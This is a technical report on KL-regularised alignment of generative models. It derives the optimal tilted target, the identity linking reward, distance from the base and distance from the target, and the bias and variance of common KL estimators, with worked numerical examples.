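# Measuring how far an aligned sampler is from its target and from the base model

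## The base model, the target and the sampler that approximates it

Developers usually build a generative AI model in two stages. They first train a network, called the base model, to imitate a very large collection of text or images. They then align it, which means adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure of quality, such as human ratings or the tests a program passes. Pushing too hard for the score can make the model less fluent, less varied and less capable in general, so most methods try to raise the score while keeping the model statistically close to the base. The best possible compromise between these two goals has an exact mathematical form. Real models only approximate it, and measuring how closely they do so is much harder than measuring how far they have moved from the base.

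In this report, a language model is a probability distribution over whole responses. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible string of text, and generating a response means drawing one string with those probabilities. The model draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An image generator is likewise a distribution over images. With the prompt held fixed, the base model gives response y probability p(y). The reward r(y) is a number that scores an output. It may come from a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, or from a set of unit tests.

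### The objective and its optimum

Maximising reward alone goes wrong even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best distribution by that standard puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so that the model answers a prompt the same way every time. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base, and to maximise

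E_q[r] − λ·KL(q‖p).

Here q is the distribution of the adjusted model and E_q[r] is the average reward of its outputs. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for any two distributions a and b is

KL(a‖b) = Σ_y a(y)·log(a(y)/b(y)).

The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from a, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under a than under b. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The penalty λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general capability survives. The proxy is rough because the divergence includes changes in probability whether or not they matter to anyone.

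*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that some recent training recipes drop the penalty. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, those recipes no longer have a unique optimum. A model that always repeats one correct answer gets the same score as a model that keeps the base model's whole range of correct answers.

With λ above zero there is one best distribution, and it has a short formula:

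π*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ).

The target is the base probability of each output multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's outputs, so base samples can help to estimate it. Dymetman gives a short proof that the optimum is unique when the reward has an upper limit. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives the general condition, which is that Z is finite.

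Moitra and colleagues also stress that KL is a choice. If the penalty instead uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far each output moves, the optimum shifts the outputs themselves towards higher reward. The KL target can only reweight outputs the base model already produces, so an output with base probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the base model assigns probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The reward is highest for C and lowest for A, and λ = 0.5.

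| Response | p | r | exp(r/λ) | p·exp(r/λ) | π* | log(π*/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.426 | −0.747 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 1.253 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.259 | 3.253 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 0.900 + 0.665 + 0.546 ≈ 2.111, so log Z ≈ 0.747. Dividing that column by Z gives the target. Its distance from the base is the average of the last column, weighted by π*:

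KL(π*‖p) ≈ −0.319 + 0.395 + 0.841 ≈ 0.917 nats.

Average reward rises from 0.11 under the base to 0.83 under the target. After the penalty, the target scores 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.917 ≈ 0.37 on the objective, compared with 0.11 for the unchanged base. A model that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its divergence from the base is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats, so it scores about −0.30.

The probability of C under the target depends heavily on λ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work with ratios of target probabilities, in which Z cancels. The log-ratio of two outputs under the target is their log-ratio under the base model plus their difference in reward divided by λ. In the example, C overtakes A once λ falls below 2/log 90 ≈ 0.444, only a little under the value in the table. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues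 call a common setting, if two outputs are equally likely under the base model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other under the target. A model that has lost variety in its outputs may therefore still match its target closely.

### Samplers that approximate the target

π* has a known formula but is hard to sample from. A language model writes from left to right, while the reward is known only once the response is complete, so the correct probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation. One way to get exact draws is to generate outputs from the base model and keep each with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). In the example, this means always keeping C, keeping B about 14% of the time and keeping A about 2% of the time, which takes about 26 generations for each response kept. With real responses and a small λ, the number of generations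 soon becomes impractical. Best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, needs fewer generations, but its outputs do not generally follow π*.

The alternative is to do the computation once, during training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, uses "amortized" for methods that learn to predict the solutions to a family of similar problems instead of solving each one from scratch. An amortised sampler is a network trained in this way to answer every prompt directly. Ordinary fine-tuning fits the description, since it moves the computation of inference into training (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). The amortisation error is KL(q‖π*), the distance between the sampler q and the target π* that remains when training stops.

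Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an example in text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They fine-tuned language models to produce the chain of reasoning that links a question to its answer. Their target weights each chain by its probability under the base model and by how probable it makes the answer, which is the formula above with λ = 1 and the log-probability of the answer as the reward. They introduced the method on a much simpler task, a prompt asking for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model's answers were 3.37 nats from the uniform distribution, and the fine-tuned model's were about 0.0001 nats from it. That last figure is more reliable than most such figures because the task has only about a hundred possible answers to tally, whereas the possible chains of reasoning are too many to tally.

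In *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train generators that turn random noise into an image in one or a few passes of a network. Their method takes a batch of generated images, computes how each should change to bring the batch closer to the target, and trains the generator to produce the changed images directly. Generation stays fast because the images need no further correction after training.

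### Two questions, and two directions of KL

How far q is from p and how far q is from π* are separate questions. Korbak and colleagues distinguished between the divergence from the target and the penalty in the objective. These are easy to confuse in practice, partly because maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖π*). Korbak and colleagues also separated alignment failures where the target does not capture what people want from those where the model does not match the target.

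In the worked example, a sampler can have the same KL from the base model as the target does and still differ from the target. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.363, B with probability 0.637, and C with probability 0. Its KL from the base is 0.917 nats, the same as the target's, but it is 0.390 nats from the target. Its average reward is 0.64, compared with 0.83 for the target, and it omits C, which should make up a quarter of its output.

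Even 0.390 understates the omission, because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(q‖π*) averages over the sampler's own outputs and rises when the sampler favours outputs that are unlikely under the target. The sampler never produces C, so the omission affects this average only through the excess of B. KL(π*‖q) averages over the target's outputs and rises when the sampler gives them too little probability. It is infinite here because C has probability 0.259 under the target and zero under the sampler.

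Dymetman describes another case where the divergence is infinite. With a right-or-wrong reward, the target approaches the base model restricted to correct answers as λ shrinks to zero. An ordinary language model q gives every string some small probability, including wrong answers, so its KL(q‖·) from that restricted distribution is infinite however good the model is.

In the literature, KL(π*‖q) is called the "forward" divergence and KL(q‖π*) the "reverse" one. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, explains that these names refer only to which argument training adjusts. Minimising the reverse divergence is commonly said to be "mode-seeking", or to settle on a few likely kinds of output, and minimising the forward one to cover everything. GX-Chen and colleagues show that whether this happens depends on how flexible the model is. When they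 fitted a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, the two divergences gave the expected results, but a flexible distribution came close to the whole target under either.

### What can be computed and what has to be estimated

For a single output y, we can usually compute p(y) from the base model, q(y) from the fine-tuned language model, and the reward with one more evaluation. However, the image generators that Lee and colleagues trained offer no practical way to compute the probability of an image, and companies often serve their strongest language models without revealing token probabilities. Nobody can compute a sum over all responses, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Z is such a sum, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that each prompt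 has its own Z.

The gap between the two questions comes down to this one number. The log-ratio log(q(y)/p(y)) contains nothing unknown, so averaging it over the sampler's outputs estimates the distance from the base. The corresponding ratio for the target is

log(q(y)/π*(y)) = log q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/λ + log Z,

and the last term is missing.

The standard tool for recovering it is the importance weight. Draw an output y from some distribution s (the base, say, or the aligned sampler) and compute

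w(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / s(y),

the target's probability before normalisation divided by the probability of drawing that output. The average weight estimates Z. If s happens to equal π*, Zhao and colleagues observe, every weight is exactly Z and one draw is enough.

The estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimate scatters across repeats of the procedure with fresh draws, and bias is the gap between the average of those repeated estimates and the true value. In the worked example, with draws from the base, the weights for A, B and C are 1, 7.389 and 54.598. The average weight over the draws is an unbiased but poor estimate of Z. With 100 draws, its standard deviation is about 0.56, while the true value is 2.111. C never appears in 37% of such batches, and the estimate then tends to fall near 1.58. Taking the logarithm also introduces bias. The logarithm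 of a single weight averages 0.22, while log Z is 0.747.

Draws from the sampler that never produces C give a worse estimate of Z, and the error is harder to detect. The weights are 2.479 for A and 1.044 for B. This spread is modest, so the effective sample size, a common summary of how uneven a set of weights is, would look acceptable. The weights average 1.565, which is less than Z by 0.546, exactly C's contribution. A million more draws would make the estimate of 1.565 look more certain without correcting it.

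## How reward, distance from the base and distance from the target are linked

For any one prompt, the unknown log Z is a constant. Averaging the log-ratio between sampler and target over the sampler's outputs therefore gives an exact equation that links average reward, distance from the base and distance from the target. With the log-ratio written out as in the previous section,

KL(q‖π*) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/λ + log Z].

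The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and log Z does not vary with y, so

KL(q‖π*) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)] − E_q[r]/λ + log Z.

The first term on the right is KL(q‖p) by definition, which leaves

KL(q‖π*) = log Z − E_q[r]/λ + KL(q‖p).

The identity holds however q was produced, so it applies to both a fine-tuned model and best-of-N. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it as a special case of a more general identity, provided that the average reward exists and, if there are infinitely many possible outputs, that at least one of the two divergences is finite, in which case both are.

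In the previous section's example, log Z is 0.747. The base model has an average reward of 0.11 and no divergence from itself, so its distance from the target is 0.747 − 0.22 = 0.527 nats. A model that always answers C has the highest possible reward, 2, and a divergence from the base of 4.605 nats. Its distance from the target is 0.747 − 4 + 4.605 = 1.352 nats, more than twice the base model's distance.

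Multiplying the identity by λ and rearranging gives a statement about the training objective:

E_q[r] − λ·KL(q‖p) = λ log Z − λ·KL(q‖π*).

The highest value the objective can reach is λ log Z, and a sampler falls short of it by λ times its amortisation error. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the result in this form. In learning theory, this shortfall is called KL-regularised regret. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, contrasts it with a laxer criterion, which requires only that a reward learned from human preferences rank the best response first. Kang proves that if the best response always leads by a clear margin, the total loss under the laxer criterion stays bounded however many rounds of feedback the learner collects. An earlier bound on KL-regularised regret grows with the logarithm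 of the number of rounds. A small amortisation error is thus a demanding standard, since it requires the right probabilities for the whole range of responses.

### Reading the identity on a plot

Researchers often plot average reward against KL from the base. Solving the identity for reward shows where the target sits on such a plot:

E_q[r] = λ log Z + λ·KL(q‖p) − λ·KL(q‖π*).

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope λ and intercept λ log Z. The target lies on the line, and every other sampler lies below it by λ times its amortisation error. In the example, the line starts at a reward of 0.374, rises by 0.5 per nat, and passes through the target at 0.917 nats and a reward of 0.832. The base model, at zero nats and a reward of 0.11, is 0.264 below the line. Dividing this gap by λ gives the base model's amortisation error of 0.527 nats.

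The developer chose λ and so knows the slope. The height of the line depends on log Z, and without it the amortisation error cannot be read from the plot. Differences are easier. For two samplers with the same target, log Z cancels:

KL(q₁‖π*) − KL(q₂‖π*) = KL(q₁‖p) − KL(q₂‖p) − (E_q₁[r] − E_q₂[r])/λ.

A developer can therefore measure that a week of training brought a model 0.2 nats closer to its target without knowing whether 0.1 or 10 nats remain.

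Which of two samplers is closer to the target can also depend on λ, because the target changes with λ. In his paper on binary rewards, Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One sampler is right 93% of the time and gives the correct outputs in the same proportions as the base model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their divergences from the base are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats. By the formula above, the first is closer to the target when λ is above about 0.064, and the second is closer when λ is below that.

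The line is easy to confuse with the reward–KL frontier, the curve showing the highest reward that any sampler can reach at each distance from the base. To draw the frontier, take the family of distributions

p_t(y) = p(y)·exp(t·r(y)) / Z_t,

where t is the strength of the tilt towards reward and Z_t is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The base model is the member with t = 0 and the target is the member with t = 1/λ. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that KL(p_t‖p) never falls as t grows from zero. Its rate of increase is t times the variance of the reward under p_t. Dymetman shows that each member has the smallest KL from the base of all distributions with the same average reward, so for t above zero the family traces the frontier. The frontier bends over as it rises and touches the straight line at one point, the target, where its slope is λ.

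Monteiro Paes and colleagues report the gap to this curve, which is how much more reward a sampler could have had at the same distance from the base. The base model has no gap, because it is the only sampler with zero divergence from itself, yet it is 0.527 nats from the target. A sampler can therefore be on the curve and still be far from the target for the λ its developer chose.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the reward gained by moving from the base to the target is λ times the sum of the two divergences between them, KL(p‖π*) and KL(π*‖p). This follows from applying the identity with q = p and with q = π*, then subtracting. In the example, the gain is 0.5 × (0.527 + 0.917) = 0.722.

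### Two samplers at the same point

The right-hand side of the identity depends on the sampler only through its average reward and its KL from the base. Two samplers at the same point on the plot are therefore equally far from the target, as measured by KL(q‖π*), but they can give the responses very different probabilities. For example, sampler A gives the three responses probabilities of 0.575, 0.425 and 0, while sampler B gives them approximately 0.7645, 0.046 and 0.1895.

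| Distribution | Average reward | KL from base | KL(q‖π*) | KL(π*‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.110 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.917 |
| Sampler A | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.299 | infinite |
| Sampler B | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.299 | 0.438 |
| Target | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0 | 0 |

The infinite entry arises because sampler A never produces response C. Sampler B produces all three responses, but its main fault is that it produces response B 4.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% under the target.

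The same thing can happen when KL(π*‖q) is finite. If sampler A gave response C one time in a million, KL(π*‖q) would be about 3.0 nats, but the sampler's position on the plot would move by less than 0.0001 along either axis. A reward curve therefore determines KL(q‖π*), provided log Z is known, but leaves KL(π*‖q) almost entirely undetermined.

Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this disagreement in trained models. Their target weighted stories from a small language model by a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. They could draw exact samples from this target by rejection, which let them measure both directions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that minimises KL(q‖π*), reached 0.98 nats in that direction and 1.32 in the other. A contrastive method, trained to cover the target, reached 1.11 and 1.07 respectively. Each method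 did better than the other in the direction closer to its own training loss, so their ranking depends on which divergence is reported.

### How errors carry over

In practice all three terms on the right of the identity are estimates. The error in the computed distance is

error in log Z + error in KL(q‖p) − (error in average reward)/λ.

Underestimating either KL(q‖p) or log Z by 0.1 nats makes the sampler look 0.1 nats closer to its target than it is. Later sections cover estimators for both. Average reward is usually the easiest of the three to measure, but its error is divided by λ. At λ = 0.001, overestimating the average reward by 0.0005 lowers the computed distance to the target by 0.5 nats.

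The errors need not be independent, and sampler A is a bad case. To within rounding, it is the target with response C deleted and the other two probabilities scaled up to fill the space. An estimate of Z from this sampler's own outputs leaves out C's contribution, as in the previous section, but here the importance weights for responses A and B are also equal, at about 1.565. Their logarithm is 0.448, and the computed distance is

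0.448 − 0.850 + 0.402 = 0.000.

The true value is 0.299, and the error comes entirely from the estimate of log Z. In general, if a sampler misses a share m of the target's probability but otherwise matches the target perfectly, KL(q‖π*) is −log(1 − m), while this procedure gives zero. Even the true KL is not very alarming, at only 0.69 nats for a sampler that misses half of the target's probability in this way.

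In the other direction of KL, the constant has the opposite sign. Zhao and colleagues write out both, and in the present notation the second is

KL(π*‖q) = E_π*[r]/λ − E_π*[log(q(y)/p(y))] − log Z.

Underestimating log Z therefore makes this divergence look too large. If samples from the target are available, adding the divergences in both directions cancels log Z, though the sum doesn't show which one is large.

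There is one free check. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so for every sampler

E_q[r]/λ − KL(q‖p) ≤ log Z.

Korbak and colleagues give a Bayesian interpretation in which the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, the target is the posterior, and the left-hand side is the evidence lower bound. If an estimate of log Z falls below this bound by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one of the three estimates is wrong. For instance, the average logarithm of a single weight drawn from the base was 0.22. Using that as log Z puts sampler A at 0.22 − 0.85 + 0.402 ≈ −0.23 nats from its target, but this distance cannot be negative.

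A positive result is much weaker evidence. The check only detects an underestimate of log Z that is larger than the sampler's true distance from the target, so it is least sensitive for the worst samplers. One remedy is to test the same estimate on a better sampler for the same prompt. For example, the faulty estimate of 0.448 gives sampler A a distance of zero from the target, which looks like success. But another distribution has the same average reward and is only 0.242 nats from the base, and the same estimate gives it an impossible distance of −0.160 from the target.

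### Wrong shape and wrong strength

That distribution is the member of the tilted family whose average reward matches the sampler's, and it splits the amortisation error exactly into two parts. The identity holds for any member of the family, with t in place of 1/λ:

KL(q‖p_t) = log Z_t − t·E_q[r] + KL(q‖p).

Subtracting this from the identity for the target removes KL(q‖p):

KL(q‖π*) − KL(q‖p_t) = log Z − log Z_t + (t − 1/λ)·E_q[r].

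The right-hand side now depends on q only through its average reward. Choose t so that p_t has the same average reward as q. Then replacing q by p_t everywhere leaves the right-hand side unchanged, while the left-hand side becomes KL(p_t‖π*) − 0. The two left-hand sides must be equal, so

KL(q‖π*) = KL(q‖p_t) + KL(p_t‖π*).

Dymetman calls this a Pythagorean theorem because the divergences add like squared lengths in a right triangle, and credits Csiszár with a related result from 1975. If rewards are bounded, a matching t exists whenever the sampler's average reward is strictly between the lowest and highest possible values.

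For sampler A the match is t ≈ 1.267, which gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.669, 0.238 and 0.094. The sampler is 0.160 nats from this distribution, which is 0.139 nats from the target, and the two distances add up to 0.299. The second distance is an error in the strength of the alignment. Perfect training with a penalty of 1/1.267 ≈ 0.79 would have produced the matching distribution, but the developer asked for a penalty of 0.5, so the alignment is too weak. A sampler can also be aligned too strongly.

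The first part is an error of shape. Dymetman proves that the matching member is the closest in the family to q, so sampler A would still be 0.160 nats from its target even if the developer chose λ in hindsight to minimize that distance. Both parts are the same size for sampler B, because it has the same reward and the same KL from the base, although its shape is wrong in a quite different way.

The plot shows both parts. The shape error is the horizontal gap between the sampler, at 0.402 nats, and the frontier at the same height, at 0.242 nats. The vertical drop from the straight line to the matching member is 0.069, and dividing it by λ gives the strength error.

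Shape is easiest to interpret when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. The matching member then has the same accuracy as the sampler and keeps the base model's proportions among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The shape error measures how far the sampler has changed those proportions, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose the base model has ten equally likely correct answers, and a sampler is right 90% of the time but always gives the same correct answer. Even if its wrong answers are distributed as in the base model, its shape error is 0.9 × log 10 ≈ 2.07 nats.

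### From one prompt to many

All of this holds for each prompt separately. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the objective is an average of separate per-prompt problems, so the best sampler must solve every one of them. The identity also holds when averaged over prompts, provided the constant is the average of log Z. The logarithm of the average Z is at least as large, so using it instead can overstate the distance.

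The split has to be computed separately for each prompt, because each prompt has its own matching t. If a single t is chosen to match the average reward over all prompts, the two parts still add up to the average distance, but the wrong-shape part now includes differences in alignment strength between prompts. Suppose two prompts both have the responses and rewards of the worked example, and a sampler matches the target on one and the base model on the other. Its average distance from the target is 0.264 nats. Computed per prompt, all of this is wrong strength, because the sampler is a member of the tilted family in both cases. With a single t of about 1.370, only 0.107 nats count as wrong strength and 0.156 as wrong shape.

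A fixed λ produces variation between prompts by itself, which should not be confused with uneven strength. Dymetman calculates that, with a right-or-wrong reward, a target that is correct 90% of the time needs λ ≈ 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and λ ≈ 0.45 if it is correct half the time. The calculation compares base models, but it applies equally to an easy and a hard prompt for the same model. A sampler trained with a single λ will therefore move different distances from the base and reach different accuracies on different prompts, even if it has no amortisation error on any of them.

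## Estimating distance from the base with the sampler's own outputs

To estimate the KL(q‖p) term in the identity for a fine-tuned language model, a developer only has to average log(q(y)/p(y)) over the sampler's responses. This average is noisy and sometimes negative, so many training libraries report a substitute. The most popular substitute is less noisy when the two models are close, but when they are far apart it can be too low in almost every sample. Using that underestimate in the identity makes the sampler look closer to its target as well.

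### Three estimators from the same samples

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out three estimators that need only the two probabilities of each sampled output. In this section, r on its own means the ratio p(y)/q(y), not the reward. The estimators are

k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½(log r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − log r,

each averaged over outputs drawn from q.

k1 is the plain log-ratio. Its average is KL(q‖p) by definition, so it is unbiased. A single value is negative whenever the base model gives the output more probability than the sampler does, and a small batch can therefore have a negative mean.

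k2 is never negative, but it is biased. The size of the bias follows from the fact that r averages exactly 1 over the sampler's outputs, since Σ q·(p/q) = Σ p = 1. Write x for log r and expand r = eˣ as a power series. The average of x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … must then be zero, and so

KL(q‖p) = −E_q[x] = E_q[k2] + E_q[x³]/6 + ….

When the two models are close, x is small and the cubic term has little effect. When they are further apart, k2 can overestimate or underestimate the distance. For example, a sampler that lowers the probability of one output from 10% to 1% and raises that of the only other output from 90% to 99% is 0.071 nats from its base, but k2 averages 0.031.

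k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This addition is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to err in the opposite direction from the estimator. When the base favours an output, k1 is negative and r − 1 is positive, so they partly cancel. The addition averages zero and leaves the mean unchanged. Because log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative either.

Sampler A from the previous section gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.575, 0.425 and 0, and its true KL from the base is 0.402 nats.

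| Estimator | Value on response A | Value on response B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.448 | 1.552 | 0.402 | 0.99 |
| k2 | 0.100 | 1.205 | 0.570 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.117 | 0.764 | 0.392 | 0.32 |

k3 has the smallest spread, but its average is 0.01 too low. The missing 0.01 is the base probability of response C. The sampler never produces C, so r averages 0.99 instead of 1. k3 is unbiased only if the sampler gives some probability to everything the base model can produce. A decoding rule that cuts off unlikely tokens breaks this condition.

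Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

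Aligned language models are often several nats from their base, where k3 does much worse. Its variance is

Var(k3) = Var(log r) + Var(r) − 2·[KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q)].

k3 has lower variance than k1 only while Var(r) is less than twice the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. In Schulman's Gaussian example, Var(r) is exp(2·KL) − 1, so k3 has the lower variance only below about 0.63 nats. At 5 nats, the standard deviation is 3.2 for k1 and 148 for k3.

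Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that a control variate with a coefficient of 1, as in k3, is not guaranteed to improve the estimate. The best coefficient is the sum of the two divergences divided by Var(r). For the bell curves at 5 nats, this is about 0.0005, so the control variate should be left out almost entirely.

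### Rare outputs and the average of k3

A large variance usually shows up as estimates that jump around. k3 can instead give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose there are two possible outputs, D and E. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sampler gives them 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁶. The true KL(q‖p) is about 2.30 nats. On output E, r is 0.1, so k1 is 2.30 and k3 is 0.1 − 1 + 2.30 = 1.40. On output D, r is 900,000, and k3 is also about 900,000. Output D appears on average once in a million draws and adds 0.9 to the mean of k3, which brings it to the correct 2.30.

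A batch of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing no D. Every value of k3 in such a batch is 1.40, so the k3 estimate is 1.40 with no visible spread. If D appears once, the k3 estimate jumps to about 91. The k1 estimate is 2.30 without D, and a single D lowers it by less than 0.002.

The size of the shortfall follows from subtracting one estimator from the other. On any batch,

mean of k3 − mean of k1 = mean of r − 1.

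Suppose the batch is missing one kind of output and represents everything else in proportion. The mean of r is then the base probability of everything else, so k3 falls short of k1 by the base probability of the missing kind, which is 0.9 in the example. When r is the ratio for a whole response, the shortfall is at most 1 nat because the mean of r cannot be negative.

The mean of r is therefore worth reporting alongside k3. A value well below 1 is a sign that the batch is missing outputs that are more likely under the base model. Adding the shortfall, 1 minus the mean of r, to k3 gives exactly k1, so k1 is the better figure to report.

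Schulman also gives an estimator, r·log r − (r − 1), for the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), using the same samples. Rare outputs affect this estimator far more. In the example, the true value is 12.1 nats, but a batch without output D gives an estimate of 0.67.

### Whole responses and summed tokens

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Libraries usually compute an estimator at each token from the two models' probabilities for that token given the text before it, then add up the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) defines k1 and k3 this way.

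The two versions of k1 are identical because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The two versions of k3 are different estimators, but they have the same average if the sampler can produce every token the base can. The two versions of k2 have different averages.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the log-ratio at each token is normally distributed and independent of the others, with a KL of 0.05 nats per token. The true total KL is then 5 nats.

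| Estimator | Average, whole response | Standard deviation, whole response | Average, summed tokens | Standard deviation, summed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| k2 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 0.72 |
| k3 | 5.0 | 148 | 5.0 | 0.72 |

Summed k3 does well here because no single token's probability has moved far from its value under the base model. Readers can't tell from the name "k3" alone whether the estimator's standard deviation is nearer 0.72 or 148.

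*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a training method that treats the response as a single unit. It uses k2 instead of k3, whose exponential term makes it unstable at the sequence level. On a Sudoku task, k2 gave stable learning and the highest final reward. This result supports training with k2, but it is a poor reason to report k2's value as a distance, given the 17.5 in the table.

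Summing k3 over tokens removes the limit of 1 nat on the shortfall. Suppose a response consists of ten tokens, each a choice between D and E with the probabilities above. The true KL is 23.0 nats. There is a 99% chance that D never appears in 1,000 such responses. If it doesn't, whole-response k3 is 22.0 nats, which is 1 nat too low, while summed k3 is 14.0 nats, because it is 0.9 nats too low at every token. Few real models change this much at every token, but a model trained to stop using certain words or formats may well have many positions where a token the base model favoured has almost disappeared.

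Some training logs give KL per token instead of per response, and converting between the two is easy to get wrong. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 1 nat, and another has 1,000 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats. The average per response is 5.5 nats. Averaging the two per-token rates gives 0.055 nats per token, and multiplying this by the mean length of 505 tokens gives 27.8 nats instead of 5.5.

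### Computing the next-token average exactly

A language model's output layer gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, but k1 uses only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues use the rest too, through Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average given part of the sample.

Start with k1 as a sum over tokens. The term for token t is log(q(y_t | y_<t)/p(y_t | y_<t)), where y_<t is the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens already written. Hold the prefix fixed and average this term over every token that the sampler might write next. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, a sum over the vocabulary that a computer can carry out in full. The estimator adds up these exact divergences along each sampled response:

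k_RB(y) = Σ_t KL(q(· | y_<t) ‖ p(· | y_<t)).

This estimator is unbiased because averaging first over the next token and then over prefixes gives the same result as averaging all at once. Every term is a true KL divergence, so the estimate can't be negative. In the ten-token example, it is 23.0 for every response, whether or not D appears. Applying the same step to summed k3 gives the same estimator, as long as the sampler can produce every token the base can, because the exact average of the control variate is then zero.

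The extra arithmetic is small because both networks already score the whole vocabulary at each position. Amini and colleagues show that the running time is of the same order as for k1.

They also state a theorem that the Rao–Blackwellised estimator's variance is never larger than k1's. This holds for each token given its prefix, but it can fail for whole responses. Suppose the sampler writes "ac" or "bd" with probability ½ each, and the base model writes "ac" with probability ¼, "bd" with ¼ and "be" with ½. Both "ac" and "bd" are twice as probable under the sampler as under the base, so k1 is always log 2 ≈ 0.693 and has no variance. For the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, the first token contributes 0.144 nats either way, and the second contributes nothing after "a" and log 3 ≈ 1.099 after "b". The estimate is therefore 0.144 for "ac" and 1.242 for "bd", which gives the correct average but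 a higher variance than k1.

This happens because errors at different tokens can cancel. In k1, choosing "b" first gives a value below the average for that position, which offsets the large divergence at the next token. The exact average removes the error at the first token, so nothing offsets the error at the second. The example is contrived to make the cancellation this complete, and the exact average clearly reduced variance in the experiments below, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so for a new pair of models.

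### A comparison on film reviews

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their base model was a version already trained to write film reviews. They trained it further to write positive ones with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and generated 4,000 continuations of each from the DPO-trained model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimate with one continuation per prompt.

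| Estimator | Estimate in nats |
|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Whole-response k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Control variate with its best coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

The spreads are small because each estimate is an average over 512 prompts. Multiplying by √512 gives the spread for a typical single continuation, about 3.6 nats for k1. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator reduces the spread from k1's 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance, so it needs about half as many continuations for the same precision. Using the control variate's best coefficient, estimated from 1,000 samples, made no visible difference, as the bell-curve calculation would suggest at this distance.

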